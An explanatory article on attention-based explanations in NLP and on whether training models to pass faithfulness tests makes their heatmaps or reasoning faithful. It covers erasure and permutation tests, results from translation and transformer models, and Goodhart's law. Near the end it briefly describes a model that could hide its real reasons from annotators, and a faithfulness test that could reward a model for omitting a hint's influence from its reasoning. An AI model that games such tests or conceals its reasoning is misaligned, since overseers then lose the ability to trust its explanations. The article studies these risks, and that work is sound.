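# Whether training a model to pass faithfulness tests makes its attention faithful

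## Attention weights, faithfulness and the tests for it

Attention is a neural network component that summarizes an input, such as a sentence, by taking a weighted average of its parts. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced it for machine translation in 2014, and it soon spread through natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The weights in the average, called attention weights, are never negative, sum to one, and are easy to display next to the input words. Many people therefore treat them as an explanation, assuming that the words with large weights are responsible for the output. Since 2019, researchers have tested that assumption by altering the weights or the words and checking whether the output changes. Some have also trained models to do well on these tests. It is an open question whether such training makes the weights explain the output or only makes the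 model better at the tests.

### How attention works

A model that labels film reviews as positive or negative can start with an encoder, which turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. In most of the experiments described below, the encoder is a recurrent network, which processes the text in both directions and carries information from word to word. Each word's hidden state therefore also contains some information about the words around it.

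Attention then gives each hidden state $h_i$ a score $s_i$. In a common version, which Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used for their classifiers, the score is

$$s_i = c^\top \tanh(W h_i + b)$$

where $W$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers that the model learns in training. In translation or question answering the score also depends on a second vector, which represents the translation so far or the question. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_i$, and the weights produce the average $\bar h$:

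$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \bar h = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

A final layer turns $\bar h$ into an output. For a binary label, it multiplies $\bar h$ by learned parameters and converts the result to a probability.

Here is the calculation for the three words "truly dull film", using one number for each hidden state instead of the hundreds in a real model. Let the hidden states be +1 for "truly", −3 for "dull" and 0 for "film", where negative numbers push towards a negative label, and let the scores be 1, 2 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 2.718, 7.389 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The weighted average of the hidden states is 0.245 × 1 + 0.665 × (−3) + 0.090 × 0 = −1.75. If the last layer squeezes this number directly into a probability, the probability of a positive label is 0.15, and the output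 is "negative".

People understandably treat the weights as reasons for the model's output. Everything the last layer receives has passed through the weighted average, and "dull" has two thirds of the weight. A heatmap, which shades each input word by its weight, would show "dull" as the darkest word, and a human reader would have picked the same one.

The formulas give two reasons for caution, however. First, the weight multiplies a hidden state rather than a word, and after a recurrent encoder the state at "film" may well carry the information that the film is dull. Second, a word's contribution depends on the state as much as on the weight. In the example, "film" would contribute nothing at any weight.

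### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the terms that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A heatmap can therefore be plausible without being faithful. Work on large language models now uses the same terms, for example in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

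Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that an explanation can be plausible and useful without being faithful. The system's heatmap highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking heatmaps and distrust the others, and they make better decisions as a result. Yet the highlighted text has nothing to do with how the system arrived at any answer. Mistaking such a heatmap for a faithful explanation can do real damage when someone relies on the reasons themselves, as a judge might when shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but false account of what drove it.

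Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Comparing the heatmap with another attribution method (any procedure that scores each input feature's influence on the output) does not establish faithfulness either, because these methods can disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports an earlier comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. There is no known correct explanation to check against, so faithfulness can only be tested indirectly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

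### Tests that alter the weights

One family of tests leaves the words and the hidden states alone and changes only the attention weights of a trained model. If the weights explain the output, then different weights should give a different output. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, use three such tests:

- Zeroing the largest weight, which is the erasure test in its attention form. Researchers usually rescale the remaining weights so that they again sum to one.
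- Making all weights equal, so that each of $m$ positions gets a weight of $1/m$.
- Permuting the weights, which means shuffling them among the positions. Moradi and colleagues require the largest weight to land somewhere new, and they shuffle several times until the output changes.

A model passes these tests when tampering changes its output. This can confuse newcomers, since in most of machine learning it is a good sign when the output stays the same. The table applies the tests to the phrase "truly dull film".

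| Weights | truly (+1) | dull (−3) | film (0) | Average | Probability of "positive" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | −1.75 | 0.15 | negative |
| Largest set to zero | 0.731 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.73 | 0.68 | positive |
| All equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.67 | 0.34 | negative |
| One shuffle | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.40 | 0.60 | positive |
| Another shuffle | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | −0.64 | 0.34 | negative |

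The model passes the test that sets the largest weight to zero and fails the one that makes all weights equal. Of the four shuffles that move the largest weight off "dull", only the one in the fourth row changes the label, so the result of the permutation test depends on how many shuffles we try. It also depends on whether we count a change in probability or only a change in label, because the probability changes a good deal in every row, even where the label stays the same.

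Moradi and colleagues score a whole model's faithfulness from 0 to 1, as the share of its output words that change under the tests. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees and that a verdict of faithful or unfaithful is too crude to be useful.

*Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019), an earlier study by the same team, ran the tests on a German-English translation model. When the model produced "accessible", most of the weight lay on the German word "verfügbar", which means the same. The team then took all the weight off "verfügbar" and gave the largest share to "alle" ("everyone"), and the model still produced "accessible". Across the test set, at least one of the three alterations left the output unchanged for 21% of content words and 68% of function words such as "the" and "of".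 A natural explanation for the gap is that a translation model can often predict the next function word from the English it has already produced, with little information from the German.

### Tests that alter the input words

The other family removes words from the input and runs the whole model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, gave these tests the form that most later papers use. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ for the input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation scores highest. Then

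$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the top-scored words. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when those words go, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only those words stay, and lower is better, in spite of the name.

In an invented example, a model labels the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." positive with a confidence of 0.96, and the heatmap ranks "great" and "liked" highest. Removing these two words lowers the confidence to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.96 − 0.55 = 0.41. Keeping only these two words gives a confidence of 0.91, so sufficiency is 0.96 − 0.91 = 0.05. The high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both evidence that the heatmap is faithful.

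Now suppose that the heatmap picks out "great" alone. Without it the model still has "I really liked it", and its confidence might be 0.93, which gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.03. Despite this low value, "great" may still have contributed to the original prediction. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) use the same review in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* to explain why. Its second sentence is enough to convey the sentiment, so removing one of two equally relevant words can have little effect. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the difficulty to an assumption behind all tests of this kind, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, when removing the supposedly important words makes the model more confident.

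DeYoung and colleagues set the number of words that count as top-scored to the average number that human annotators marked as evidence in the dataset. They also average the result over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and compare every result with the value for randomly chosen words.

They compared attention weights on film reviews with two other attribution methods, gradients and LIME. Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change at each word, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. Attention was the most plausible of the three, agreeing best with the words that annotators had marked. It scored 0.417 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.385 for gradients and 0.280 for LIME. The order was reversed on comprehensiveness, which tests faithfulness, with 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME. On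 a fact-checking dataset, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random words.

Both families of tests are called erasure, but they test different things. Zeroing the weight on "dull" removes one hidden state from the average, but the encoder has already processed the word, and its neighbours' states may still carry it. This therefore tests only the attention layer. Deleting "dull" from the text removes it everywhere, and the encoder then computes new hidden states and new weights for the remaining words. This tests the effect of the word itself, and it works for any attribution method. Both tests run the model under unusual conditions, the first with weights it did not compute and the second with words missing from the text.

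### The debate of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) brought permutation into the debate by shuffling the weights of trained models 100 times for each input and recording the median change in the output. The change was often tiny, even where a single word had held a large weight. They also searched for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in text classification. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was 0.01 with both, on a scale where 1 is positive. They argued that the two words cannot both be the reason for the prediction, so a heatmap of either set of weights is misleading. However, altering the weights did change the output for hospital records that the model had labelled as diabetic,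 probably because a few strongly indicative words determined the label. Jain and Wallace also conceded that the attention layer itself might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

Serrano and Smith independently tested attention by zeroing weights. Zeroing the largest weight usually had more effect than zeroing one picked at random, which is evidence in attention's favor. But in 84% to 90% of test documents across their four datasets, neither removal changed the decision. They then removed hidden states in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with an order based on gradients. For every model with an encoder, the number of documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order did. In models without an encoder, where each weight belongs to a single word, attention did about as well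 as gradients or better. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the encoder, which spreads the information from a few words over many hidden states.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a model's layers learn together, and that the last layer learns to work with the weights that the attention layer computes. Overwriting those weights in a fixed model creates a state that training never produced, so the output is little evidence of how the model normally works. They added that a second explanation does not make the first one false, especially when the model must reduce a 179-word review to a single number. Some datasets were also poor test cases because a model trained with all weights equal did nearly as well on them. On one news dataset it scored 0.960, against 0.964 with ordinary attention. (*Attention Interpretability Across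 NLP Tasks* (2019) similarly reported that equal weights caused an average loss of about half a point of accuracy in one group of tasks, but far larger losses in translation.) For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to give the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. They partly succeeded, though the new weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. The new weights were also mostly poor guides for a simpler model that processed each word on its own. On film reviews, that model scored 0.700 with the new weights and 0.905 with the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may well provide plausible explanations, but that anyone who wants the one faithful explanation should hesitate.

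Wiegreffe and Pinter's second model also showed that training can deliberately change the relation between attention weights and output. They weakened the relation, and Moradi and colleagues later strengthened it by rewarding a translation model during training for changing its output under the tests. This raises the question of whether a model that fails the tests can be trained to pass them, and what passing would then show.

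## Training attention to pass erasure, permutation and masking tests

At each step of training, gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect a number called the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. A faithfulness test cannot be used directly as the loss because its result is a yes or no, such as whether the output word changes when someone zeroes the largest attention weight. A tiny change to a parameter almost never changes that result, so gradient descent cannot use it to work out which way to adjust the parameters.

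Researchers get around this by training on a probability. The model first runs normally and produces its output $\hat y$. It then runs again with some of the attention weights or input words altered, and the loss depends on how probable $\hat y$ still is. The full training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct answer. $L_{\text{faith}}$ is the faithfulness loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The faithfulness loss refers to the model's own output, whether that output is right or wrong. If the alteration takes away what the heatmap marks as important, the loss falls as $\hat y$ becomes less probable. If the alteration keeps only what the heatmap marks as important, the loss falls as $\hat y$ becomes more probable.

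### A translation model trained on altered weights

Moradi and colleagues wrote such a loss for the three tests that alter attention weights. With the settings they used when training on all three, it is

$$L_{\text{faith}} = 0.5 \log p(\hat y \mid \text{zeroed}) + 0.375 \log p(\hat y \mid \text{equal}) + 0.125 \log p(\hat y \mid \text{shuffled})$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its original output word when it uses the altered weights. This logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so lowering the loss means making the original word improbable whenever the weights are altered.

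For the phrase "truly dull film", the small model described earlier gave "negative" a probability of 0.85. Zeroing the largest attention weight lowered this to 0.32, making the weights equal lowered it to 0.66, and one of the shuffles lowered it to 0.40. The logarithms of these three probabilities are −1.14, −0.42 and −0.92, and their weighted sum is −0.84. If the output did not depend on the attention weights, the probability would stay at 0.85 in all three cases and the sum would be −0.16. Training lowers this sum, which pushes the model towards dropping its original answer when someone alters the weights.

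When Moradi and colleagues used the new loss from the start, the model trained poorly, because it could not learn to react to altered weights before it had learned to give correct translations a reasonable probability. They therefore trained the model normally first, then fine-tuned it with the faithfulness loss added. Because the faithfulness loss has no lower limit and could outweigh the ordinary loss, they capped its size at 2.5 for each output word. A logarithm of −2.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.08, and once the original word's probability falls below that, making the word even less likely does not reduce the faithfulness loss further.

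The model was a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with about 82 million parameters. It computed a single set of attention weights for each output word. Moradi and colleagues chose it over the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, because a transformer computes many sets. These may differ in faithfulness, and it is not obvious how to combine them into one score.

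The table gives the percentage of output words that changed under each test in Czech-English translation. "All" means the word changed under all three tests. The last row shows results for a different kind of training, which penalized spread-out weights.

| Added to the loss | Content words: zeroed | Equal | Shuffled | All | Function words: zeroed | Equal | Shuffled | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
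| Nothing | 83 | 90 | 94 | 78 | 46 | 48 | 64 | 33 |
| Zeroing | 91 | 93 | 98 | 86 | 84 | 87 | 95 | 74 |
| Equal weights | 84 | 98 | 97 | 83 | 56 | 98 | 91 | 54 |
| Shuffling | 86 | 95 | 96 | 83 | 74 | 97 | 98 | 71 |
| All three | 91 | 99 | 98 | 89 | 83 | 98 | 98 | 82 |
| Entropy penalty | 78 | 90 | 94 | 73 | 46 | 48 | 64 | 33 |

In the Czech-English model, training on all three tests raised the share of words that passed all of them from 78% to 89% for content words and from 33% to 82% for function words. In the German-English model, the shares rose from 76% to 89% and from 32% to 86%. Words with little meaning of their own gained most. In the Czech-English model, the rate for punctuation rose from 28% to 66%, while the rate for numbers rose from 79% to 86%.

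Scores also rose on tests that were not in the loss. When a model was trained only on shuffled weights, its pass rate for function words under equal weights went from 48% to 97%. This makes it less likely that the model had just memorized a response to one alteration. Transfer was much weaker in other directions. Training on equal weights raised the pass rate on the zeroing test only from 46% to 56% for function words and from 83% to 84% for content words, and in German-English the content-word rate stayed at 81%. Zeroing is more selective than the other two changes, since it removes one hidden state from the average and leaves the rest in their old proportions. A model can probably learn to react to a thoroughly scrambled average without depending on any one word.

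Moradi and colleagues read the results as a sign that the loss "seems to tighten the dependence of the decoder on the attention component". The decoder, which generates the English, seems to have produced many function words from the preceding English alone before fine-tuning. Afterwards it used the source sentence for these words too. The team points out that anyone who considers this unnecessary could leave function words out of the faithfulness loss, but they suspect that attention to the source also helps with function words in long sentences.

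Fine-tuning did not raise the pass rates by concentrating the weights on fewer words. That could have made the output change more often, because removing the largest weight would have removed more of the average. But Moradi and colleagues found that the weights became slightly more spread out. Normalized entropy, which is 0 when one word has all the weight and 1 when all words have the same weight, was 0.23 for the original model and 0.27 after training on all three tests. They also trained a model with a penalty on entropy, which made its weights much sharper, with an entropy of 0.11. Its pass rate for content words fell from 78% to 73% and its rate for function words stayed at 33%, because sharper weights change what goes into the average without making the decoder use it.

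Fine-tuning slightly raised BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human reference translations, from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech-English and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German-English. Each figure is the average of three separately trained models, and the ordinary models received extra training steps to keep the comparison fair. In one German sentence meaning "it's all here, it's all online", the ordinary model translated the first part as "it 's all right", while the fine-tuned model correctly wrote "it 's all here". Altering the attention weights had not changed the ordinary model's translation, which suggests that it had completed a common English phrase without using the German. The small gain in BLEU fits the idea that the decoder relied less on such guesses after fine-tuning.

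One reason the pass rates look better than they otherwise would is that the permutation test shuffles repeatedly, and a word fails only if every shuffle leaves it unchanged. If a single shuffle had a 30% chance of changing a word, and the chances were independent, five shuffles would change it at least once 83% of the time. This helps explain why even the ordinary model passed the permutation test for 94% of content words and 64% of function words, its highest rates on any of the three tests.

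Moradi and colleagues also used faithfulness scores to choose the models for the table. They saved several versions during training and, among those within 0.5 BLEU of the best on validation data, took the one with the highest faithfulness score. This is a reasonable way to find a model that does well on both translation and faithfulness, and the reported rates come from separate test data, but it means the tests influenced the result through both the loss and the choice of model. Even the transfer from shuffled to equal weights is not fully independent evidence, because the score used to choose the model could include the equal-weights test.

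### A transformer trained on removed words

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA* (Interpretability via Regularized Attention), trained transformers on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two tests that remove input words. Their main experiments used Electra, a language model for classifying text, on film reviews (IMDb), on deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and on answering questions about a passage (SQuAD).

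Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and each head computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key, for every token (a word or piece of a word). How much one token attends to another depends on how well the first token's query matches the second token's key. For a text of 200 tokens, a single head therefore produces a 200 by 200 table of weights, so a transformer has no single attention weight for each word.

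Xie and colleagues reduce all of this to one score per token. They multiply the queries and keys of each head by learned coefficients, normalize them, and average each token's match over all the queries in the text. Other learned coefficients set how much each head and each layer counts, and the final scores sum to one. In trials that switched on one group of coefficients at a time, those applied to the queries and keys helped most, and those for whole layers helped least.

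The resulting heatmap is a learned summary of the query and key projections, although it looks like a display of attention weights. The transformer still mixes information with its ordinary attention weights, and none of the formulas for the summary feeds its scores back into the prediction. The heatmap is therefore less closely connected to the prediction than in the translation model, where the decoder received its information about the source sentence through the weights shown in the heatmap.

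With $p$ for the probability of the predicted label and $r$ again for the top-scored words, the two losses, slightly rearranged, are

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \mu_c - [\log p(x) - \log p(x \setminus r)]\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \mu_s - [\log p(r) - \log p(x)]\bigr)$$

The constants $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are margins. Once the difference in square brackets reaches the margin, the loss for that example is zero. Without the margin, the comprehensiveness loss could become a very large negative number, the same problem that the cap of 2.5 solved in translation. Xie and colleagues tried margins from 0.1 to 1 and reported results for $\mu_c = 1$ and $\mu_s = 0.1$.

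These margins are hard to meet. In the earlier film review, the model's confidence was 0.96 for the full text and 0.55 without "great" and "liked", so the comprehensiveness loss is 1 − log(0.96/0.55) = 0.44. To bring the loss to zero, the confidence without the two words would have to fall to 0.35, which would change the model's label to negative. The same holds for every task with two labels, since a margin of 1 requires the probability to fall by a factor of about 2.7, from at most 1 to at most 0.37. The training therefore favors a model that changes its label when the top-scored words are removed, even if the rest of the review is still mildly positive.

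The sufficiency loss in the example is 0.1 − log(0.91/0.96) = 0.15. It would reach zero only if the model were about 10% more confident with two words than with the whole review. That is impossible here, because its confidence with the whole review is already 0.96 and no probability exceeds 1. For confident predictions, the loss therefore always stays above zero and keeps pushing the model towards certainty about fragments.

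The table compares Electra's scores for the heatmap before training (an average of the attention weights in all layers) with those for the better of two trained versions. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency scores are better. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness before | After | Accuracy change | Sufficiency before | After | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
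| IMDb | 0.115 | 0.323 | −2.3 | 0.157 | 0.040 | −0.2 |
| SNLI | 0.099 | 0.427 | −3.7 | 0.514 | 0.220 | −0.9 |
| SQuAD | 0.018 | 0.126 | −1.9 | 0.620 | 0.459 | −0.5 |

Comprehensiveness almost tripled on film reviews and more than quadrupled on SNLI. The trained heatmaps also beat LIME, which scored 0.139 on film reviews and 0.179 on SNLI. Their lead over a simpler trained summary, which learns coefficients only for attention heads, is less certain. The simpler summary scored 0.275 on film reviews, with a standard error of 0.253 over five runs, so its difference from the heatmaps' 0.323 could easily be chance.

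As with the translation model, the published numbers are the best found in a search. Xie and colleagues report each model's best iteration and say the method is sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They tried 16 settings with Llama-2, a larger language model, on film reviews. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.205 to 0.325 and sufficiency from 0.016 to 0.278. They report the best value of each, 0.325 and 0.016, in their main results.

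It is also hard to tell what the training changed. The heatmap's scores have to be turned into a yes-or-no decision about which words to remove. This cut-off brings back the earlier problem, because a slightly higher score for "liked" usually leaves the same words in the top group. Some methods pass an approximate gradient through such a cut-off, but *IvRA* doesn't name one in its main text or appendix. Without one, the two losses would only train the model to respond more strongly when the words already picked are removed, and would not train the heatmap to pick better words.

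The paper also does not fully specify which parameters are trained. The main text describes the losses as acting on a set of weights inside the added attention modules. The appendix gives update rules for one of the other training goals, but it refers to the attention parameters and the model's parameters without separating them, so it is unclear whether the rest of the network stays fixed. Accuracy fell by as much as 3.7 points under the comprehensiveness loss, so training must have changed the predictions themselves. Adjusting only the coefficients that produce the heatmap could not have done this unless the heatmap feeds into the prediction.

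Xie and colleagues also wrote loss functions for two other goals, simulatability and consistency. Simulatability is high when a second model can learn from the heatmaps to predict the first model's outputs, and consistency is high when similar inputs get similar heatmaps. Training for consistency lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 10.4 points. They also trained models on combinations of the four goals. Each of these models did worse on a given goal than a model trained on that goal alone, including when the combination was comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are both supposed to measure faithfulness.

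The comparison is only with specialists, so it does not show that combined training made the models worse than they were before training. Still, the result contrasts with that of the translation model, which got its best overall pass rate from training on all three tests together. Those three tests all require the output to change when the attention weights change. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can more easily require different heatmaps. In the film review, a heatmap must highlight both "great" and "liked" to score well on comprehensiveness, while "great" alone may be enough for sufficiency.

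The choice of normalizing function shows the same tension. Softmax gives every token some weight, while sparsemax can set weights to exactly zero. Softmax produced the best comprehensiveness on all three datasets, and sparsemax produced the best sufficiency. Xie and colleagues suggest that longer explanations are naturally more comprehensive. The test removes a fixed share of the words, up to 50%, so length would matter mainly when sparsemax gives weight to too few words to fill that share and the test has to make up the rest from words tied at zero.

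Training a heatmap for comprehensiveness did not make it more convincing to people. On film reviews in which annotators had marked the evidence, the trained heatmap's agreement with them was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.68 for the plain average of attention weights and 0.78 for the heatmap trained for simulatability. The gap between 0.62 and 0.68 is small, but a faithfulness loss has no term for plausibility, so it may move the heatmap away from what a reader would highlight.

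UNIREX and REFER, two other frameworks for explaining text classifiers, use similar losses but train a separate extractor to select the words, so they do not use the model's own attention as the explanation.

### Large language models

More recent work applies the idea to large language models that write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is treated as the explanation, and the worry is that the model may reach its answer in some other way. Most of these methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward can be any number, including a 1 or 0 for yes or no, so a test result can serve as the reward directly, without going through probabilities.

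*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) trains a mask on the model's attention to find the tokens in the reasoning that the model needs for the correct answer. The mask is added to the attention scores before the softmax. Adding a number $m$ to a token's score multiplies its weight by $e^m$ before the weights are rescaled, so a value of −1 cuts the weight to 37% of its former size and a very large negative value removes the token. Because the mask can take any value in between, gradient descent can adjust it.

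Besides rewarding correct answers, they use this mask to compute a second reward for reasoning that influences the final prediction. While training in the translation experiments changed how the model responded to altered attention weights, this training is meant to change what the model writes, so that more of the text contributes to the answer. The exact reward is somewhat unclear, because the printed formula gives the highest score to tokens that the mask still suppresses, which conflicts with the accompanying explanation.

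Höth and colleagues tested the method with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They compared its accuracy, the length of its reasoning and the types of words in that reasoning with those of a model trained without the extra reward. They left to future work the question of whether the reasoning had become more faithful. The paper shows that a measured effect of attention can serve as a reward, but it does not yet provide a result like the pass rates in translation.

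*Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a related reward for models that reason about images. The method hides the image and finds the tokens in the response whose predictions change. It then rewards correct answers in which the model attends more strongly to the image at those tokens than at the others. In their work on translation, Moradi and colleagues took the attention weights as given and trained the output to depend on them. This method instead measures how the predictions depend on the image first, then trains the weights to match. The reward does not require that altering the attention weights would change the answer.

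The measurement distinguishes this method from training that only specifies which tokens a model should attend to, such as *CAT* (2025). CAT's loss requires tokens marked in advance as causally related to the next word to receive, on average, at least a set multiple of the attention that the remaining tokens receive. A model can meet this requirement without any check on whether the extra attention affects its output.

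*Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, 2025) uses nearly the same loss as the translation team, but damages the model's written reasoning instead of its attention weights. It introduces logical errors into the reasoning and penalizes the model if the flawed version still leads to the original answer. The paper reports that faithfulness improved by up to 70 percentage points across tasks in arithmetic, logic, question answering and programming. However, it measures faithfulness by how sensitive the answer is to such errors, which is very close to what the training rewarded.

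A loss of this kind is one-sided, because the score improves the more often the output changes after tampering. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a two-sided reward for a model's explanations of its own decisions. The method changes the input and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the altered part. The model earns the reward if both happen or if neither does. It gains nothing by mentioning everything regardless of influence, or by letting every alteration change its decision. The paper presents this as protection against simple ways of gaming the reward, but the reward is still a proxy for a particular faithfulness metric, the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset.

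Erasure can also supply the training examples. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) erases input words to estimate how much each one influences a model's prediction, and builds explanations from the influential words. It first checks that these explanations score higher on faithfulness than the model's own, then trains the model to write explanations like them.

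All of these methods depend on better test scores indicating greater faithfulness, and there is evidence that they sometimes do not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) examined a test that blocks attention from a model's answer to its reasoning and measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift. A large shift should mean that the model needs its reasoning. The paper compared two models on hard science questions that came with a hint, using only cases where the hint had changed the answer. Four large language models acting as judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, against 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The blocking test ranked the models in the opposite order, with a smaller shift for Qwen3-8B. Gradient-based measures gave the same ranking as the judges.

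A reward based on the blocking test could therefore have favored the model that more often omitted the hint from its reasoning. Jia and colleagues concluded that the test is unreliable on its own, and in their own training they did not change the reward but restricted how information could flow during the updates. The judges' verdict is also imperfect, because a model can mention a hint in its reasoning and still take the answer directly from the question. The blocking test and the judges may have measured different aspects of faithfulness, in which case a model trained to do well on one could still do badly on the other.

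## What a higher test score can mean

Moradi and colleagues describe their faithfulness score as measuring how far people can trust a heatmap to reflect a translation model's reasoning. In Czech-English translation, training on the tests raised this score for function words from 33% to 82%. If the description still holds after training, people can now trust those heatmaps much more than before. Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target, is a reason to doubt that the description still holds. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency "cease to be useful" once someone optimizes them.

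Applied to attention, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Passing a test is evidence of faithfulness only because faithful models tend to pass and unfaithful models tend to fail.
2. Training on the test rewards a model for passing, by whatever route it does so.
3. Some routes to a pass leave the heatmap empty as an explanation.
4. After such training, a pass is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it was before.

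### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule makes the conclusion more exact. Let $F$ stand for a faithful model and $U$ for an unfaithful one, ignoring for the moment that faithfulness comes in degrees. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{pass})}{P(U \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(F)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid F)}{P(\text{pass} \mid U)}$$

The strength of the evidence from a pass is the pass rate of faithful models divided by that of unfaithful ones. Suppose 80% of faithful models pass and 20% of unfaithful ones do, a ratio of 4. If half of all models are faithful, a model that passes has an 80% chance of being faithful. Now suppose that after training on the test, the pass rates are 98% and 90%. The ratio is then about 1.09, and a pass raises the chance only from 50% to 52%.

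These numbers are invented. Training may also make more models faithful, which would raise $P(F)/P(U)$. If 70% of the trained models were faithful, a model that passed would have a 72% chance of being faithful. Nearly all of that confidence would come from what we believe about the training rather than from the pass. So the training may have worked even if a pass is weak evidence of faithfulness.

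The first premise seems to hold for ordinary translation models. Before the extra training, Moradi and colleagues' Czech-English model passed the tests for 64% of nouns, 50% of verbs and 17% of particles (small grammatical words such as the "up" in "give up"). A model usually needs the source sentence to produce a noun, but it can often guess a particle from the English around it. The scores were therefore higher where one would expect the model to rely on attention.

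The link between faithfulness and test scores is loose, however. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes Jain and Wallace's results to mean that several attention patterns can carry out the same computation. If so, a model could use its attention weights and still fail a test because the altered weights worked equally well. Jacovi and Goldberg sort the existing tests by three underlying assumptions, and a test is good evidence only where its assumption is true. But the argument still holds if the link is only a tendency, and if the tests were poor evidence even before training, that would be a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the scores.

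The second premise follows from the form of the loss. The translation team's faithfulness loss depends only on the probability of the original output under altered weights, not on why that probability falls, so it does not distinguish between ways of passing. Training still cannot reach every conceivable way of passing, because the ordinary loss requires good translations and fine-tuning starts from a working model.

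This matters for the third premise, which requires not only that an empty route exists but that training takes such routes often enough to raise the share of unfaithful models that pass. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which concerns language models that explain themselves in words, warns that a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where human annotators would disapprove of its real reasons, and still score well on most cases. The paper does not present this as something observed in training.

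### Variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy because of optimization. Here the goal is faithfulness and the proxy is the test score. The paper distinguishes four variants, which differ in how much damage they do and how they can be addressed.

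Regressional Goodhart occurs when people select for an imperfect proxy and so also select for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the score equals the goal, here faithfulness, plus random noise. If the two are normally distributed with equal variance, a trained model that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points above average in faithfulness. This applies when researchers save several versions of a model and choose the one with the best faithfulness score, as the translation team did among versions that translated about equally well. The problem is mild because the highest-scoring version is still the best guess, and researchers can discount its score.

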